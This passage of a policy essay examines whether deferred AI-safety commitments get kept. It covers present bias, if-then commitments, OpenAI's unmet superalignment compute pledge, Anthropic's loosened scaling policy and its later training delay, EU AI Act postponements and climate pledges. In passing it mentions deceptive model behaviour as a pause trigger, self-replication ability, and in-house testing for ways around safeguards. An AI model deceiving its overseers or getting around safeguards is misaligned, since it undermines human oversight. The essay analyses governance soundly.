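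Liability makes developers compensate people after their systems harm them. This gives developers a reason to use what they know about their own models, but they can't pay out more than they own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company expects to pay at most $1 billion, so it has far too little reason to be careful. After an extinction, nobody would be left to compensate. A tax collects money in advance, so it can fund protection against harms too large for any company to compensate.

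## Checking that a postponed payment will be made

A government can pass a tax on AI training today that starts in five years, and a company can promise to slow down later. The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that people will make postponed payments when they fall due. If they might not, the chance of default has the same effect as the chance of being too late. In the earlier example of a danger that had a 50 percent chance of being real and would cost 1,000, waiting was cheaper only if the chance of being too late was below about 2 percent. A payer who breaks one promise in 50 uses up nearly all of that 2 percent.

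### Why sensible plans get dropped

*Present bias* is the habit of giving extra weight to whatever happens immediately. If people instead discount at a constant rate, a plan that looks worthwhile a year ahead still looks worthwhile on the day, unless they have learned something new.

Suppose a safety programme costs 100 and brings protection worth 130 a year later. A government counts this year's costs and benefits in full and all later ones at 70 percent, with no other discounting. If it plans the programme for next year, the plan is worth

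$$0.7\times 130-0.7\times 100=21,$$

so it approves. When next year comes, the cost is immediate and the same programme is worth

$$0.7\times 130-100=-9.$$

The government therefore postpones the programme by another year, which again looks worth 21. It can do this every year while sincerely intending each time to carry out the programme the next year.

A milder bias can have the same result. If the government counts later years at 80 percent, paying today is worth 4, but a promise to pay next year seems to be worth 24. As long as the government believes its promise, it will wait unless the chance that the danger strikes before then exceeds 83 percent. Without the bias, it would pay at once, because waiting gains nothing.

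A government can act like this even if nobody in it is impatient, because ministers take the blame for a cost today and their successors get the credit for the protection. A developer that plans to slow down once its models become dangerous will probably find that by then they are also very valuable and a competitor is close behind. The people who made the promise may also have left. If the payer decides whether the payment is due, it saves money each time it says "not yet", and it can keep saying so without lying when the evidence is ambiguous.

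### Paying only if the danger appears

The best-known way to organize a deferred payment is the *if-then commitment*, which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, set out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer commits to having certain protections in place if an AI model has a certain capability, and to delaying the model if they are not. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure that ordinary users couldn't get that help.

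The commitment is attractive because the expensive part falls due only if the capability appears. People who disagree about whether it ever will can still agree on what to do if it does. The commitment should also lead to earlier work. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that one aim was to create "forcing functions". If a company can't train its next model without a protection, it has a commercial reason to get the protection ready.

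A commitment like this is credible only if it meets some demanding conditions:

- **A measurable trigger.** Two people with the same test results should agree on whether the model has reached it.
- **A lead time longer than the work needs.** If strong security takes two years to build, the trigger has to go off at least two years before the dangerous model exists.
- **Funds set aside.** A donor who saves for later can put the money in a charitable fund that can't return it. A company would have to reserve chips and staff that its other teams can't claim.
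- **An outside judge.** Someone who doesn't bear the cost should decide whether the trigger has gone off, and should have the evidence to do so.

Lead time is easy to overestimate when progress is speeding up. Anthropic's first policy of this kind aimed to warn of danger while a model was still a sixfold scale-up away from a dangerous threshold. In an illustration Anthropic uses elsewhere, computing power and algorithms together give a ninefold scale-up each year. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months. If the pace doubles, to an 81-fold scale-up each year, the margin lasts about five months.

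*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks what triggers for a pause people would have chosen in 2020. It suggests that the list would have included deceptive behaviour, and argues that AI has since done or nearly done everything on it without causing a pause. Nobody had actually promised to pause, and people may have had good reasons to become less worried about some of these behaviours. But a written trigger can also be met without a pause, because a capability tends to look less alarming once it has arrived and nothing terrible has followed.

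### OpenAI's 20 percent

The four-year pledge that Gan recounts comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published in July 2023. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team less than a year later. Citing half a dozen unnamed sources, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent. Its budget came from the company's ordinary allocation. Managers reassessed that allocation every quarter and routinely turned down the team's requests for more.

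OpenAI had promised the computing power to alignment as a whole rather than to one team, and expected other teams to contribute, so the team's small share doesn't prove that the company broke its word. The larger problem is that nobody could have proved whether it did. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 percent, or whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years with the bulk in the fourth. The *New Yorker* later found, according to Tech Brew, that the team got about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. That is too little for an even split but fits the schedule that leaves most of the computing power until the fourth year.

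The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had in 2023. If the company spread the promised amount evenly over four years and its total computing power doubled every year, the share would fall from 5 percent of the total in the first year to about 0.6 percent in the fourth.

The people who might have insisted that the team get its promised computing power then left. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Kahn's sources said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over chips, though one of them said the shortages had begun earlier. Leike resigned in May 2024, complaining publicly that the team had struggled for computing power. By August, according to Fortune's *Exodus at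 OpenAI* (2024), nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left.

OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions about the pledge. After Leike's departure, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model, and stressed rigorous testing and learning from experience. That may be a reasonable research strategy, but their statement didn't explain what happened to the 20 percent. The pledge had no reserved funds and no outsider to judge whether it was kept. It also had no schedule, so it couldn't be overdue before July 2027.

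### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. The table shows the changes that matter most for deferral and the reasons given for them in the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of three, and no fixed sixfold margin | Frequent tests crowded out better ones, and the science couldn't support a precise margin |
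| October 2024 | Signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own lead to more tests, not automatically to stronger protections | At the level first chosen, the ability didn't justify those protections |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | Dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Few employees could do it, and misuse by outside users was the main danger |
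| February 2026 | The strictest standards become recommendations for the whole industry | A company that paused alone could leave the least careful developers to set the pace |
| July 2026 | The threshold for automated AI research doesn't count as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing | The threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration |

Several of these reasons are good, and a policy that never changed would soon have been useless. But most of the changes gave the company more leeway. The two that removed the fixed margin and the promise to define tests in advance weakened its guarantee of lead time. Anthropic (2026) also discloses on its policy page that it finished one round of tests three days late and responded partly by doubling the interval.

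The policy has also led Anthropic to adopt protections it had postponed. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections that the policy required for models that could help people make biological weapons. It applied them as a precaution, before it had established that the model was that capable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The February 2026 revision changed that promise. In the current version, Anthropic promises a delay mainly when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, or when it has strong evidence that all competitors with similar models have made them safe and it must catch up with their standard. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but that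 is a statement of intent.

This is the logic of Tan's race model, in which fear of a rival cancels the fear of catastrophe. Anthropic withdrew the promise even though it admitted that the situation it feared, in which its own pause made the world less safe, had "not yet arisen". In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group on AI governance, considers it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Honesty helps outsiders to plan, since a government that knows a company won't stop alone can write a law that stops everyone. But withdrawing the promise also removes the forcing function that Karnofsky wanted.

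Anthropic hopes to replace that pressure with public goals that have deadlines. One goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that works at least as well as the combined efforts of hundreds of outside testers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on October 6, 2026, nearly three months early. This is a success, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

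### A trigger goes off

The policy's most important trigger is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from AI doing the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares what Anthropic told investors about this trigger in three successive stock-market filings. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had happened before. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

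METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already examined the question with access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private figures, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to separate 1.97 from 2, so even an honest judge could have answered either way.

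Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision about risk. Once models have passed this threshold, the policy requires an outside review if the public version of the risk report omits important information. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't block a model. Their independence has varied. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) but removed nothing from it. It let METR publish the main conclusions of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. That concern is fair, but the redactions mean that readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument.

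Three weeks after the announcement, Anthropic gave up some development time and staff for safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, on top of dozens moved earlier. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the delay is meant to let safety and security keep up with the pace of development.

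In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He asks for laws that would bind every developer. Nolan describes one such rule, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference is a rough guide to how much less delay it will accept if its rivals don't have to wait too.

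So a company can pay even after weakening its promise to do so, and the cost may be smaller than it fears. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent after the announcement, although investors might react differently to a delay of a year. The episode gives no assurance about next time, because Anthropic chose the amount and can choose again.

### The EU's high-risk rules

A company can't rewrite the law, but a legislature can, so a legal deadline may also be postponed. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, providers of "high-risk" AI, such as systems that sort job applicants or assess borrowers, had until August 2, 2026 to meet duties that include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the deadline was a year later. These deadlines have now moved to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. *EU Digital Omnibus on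 AI Enters Into Force*, an article in The National Law Review, dates the change to July 27, 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. It said that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were official guidance and the appointment of national authorities. Applying the duties without them, it said, would raise costs and make the law less effective. This is a reasonable argument, since companies can't easily follow a rule before it is clear what compliance involves.

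Against the four conditions, the original deadline was clear, and courts and public authorities would have judged compliance, but it failed on lead time because the supporting work needed more than two years. The Commission first suggested starting the duties some months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with the later dates as a backstop. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for and leave less to the Commission's judgment. But if the standards are late again, the duties could be delayed again for the same reason. Koh and Sanguanmoo looked for a rule that a regulator would never want to replace, and a deadline that depends on other people finishing their work on time is unlikely to be one.

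The delay has little bearing on extinction risk, because the Act's separate duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

### What happened to climate pledges

Governments have been setting climate targets for their successors for three decades. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich and formerly communist countries accepted limits on their average emissions for 2008 to 2012, by which time most of the leaders who had agreed to them would be out of office. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 countries that took part fully had complied, though nine of them exceeded their limits and made up the difference with credits from elsewhere.

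The score makes the treaty look more successful than it was, for two reasons. First, countries that expected to miss their targets could stay out or leave. The United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada withdrew in 2011, when its environment minister put the cost of complying at about C$14 billion. With those two included, 27 of 38 countries, or 71 percent, kept their own emissions within the limit. Second, many of the targets were easy to meet. Emissions in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed along with its industry before the treaty existed. That collapse accounted for most of the amount by which the group as a whole beat its target.

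Britain is a stronger case. Its Climate Change Act of 2008 requires governments to set five-year limits on emissions about 12 years ahead, and an independent committee reports every year on whether they are on course to meet them. Britain met the first three limits, which ran from 2008 to 2022, though the financial crisis and the pandemic helped by reducing emissions.

Promises of money have been kept less well. In 2009, rich countries pledged to provide and raise $100 billion a year for climate action in poorer countries by 2020. The OECD counted $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021, and the total passed $100 billion only in 2022. The countries had never agreed how much each of them owed, so each could blame the others for the shortfall. This is the closer parallel for AI safety because a safety budget also has to be paid by somebody and can't be met through a recession. A climate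 payment that arrives two years late still does most of its good, but that may not be true of a safety payment due just before a dangerous model appears.

### Signs that a payment will not come

People rarely announce that they have given up on a deferred payment. An outsider can still look for some signs well before it falls due:

- **The date has moved but the preparation has not.** A second delay for the same reason is much worse news than the first. For the EU, the thing to watch is whether companies have usable standards by the middle of 2027.
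- **The trigger gets harder to reach as it gets closer.** People who are honestly learning should sometimes find that they had set it too high, so a run of changes that all loosen the promise is suspicious.
- **Nobody can say how much has been paid so far.** Anyone who promises a share of computing power should be able to give last year's figure and explain how they calculated it.
- **The work has lost its defender.** When the person who could win budget arguments leaves, the next quarterly allocation is more informative than the farewell statement.
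- **The promise depends on rivals, but the payer spends little on finding out what they are doing.** A company that will slow down only if others do should be paying for ways to check, such as the records of chip use that Dean and Larsen propose.
- **The outside judge can publish a verdict but not the evidence.** This matters most when the measurement is close to the trigger.
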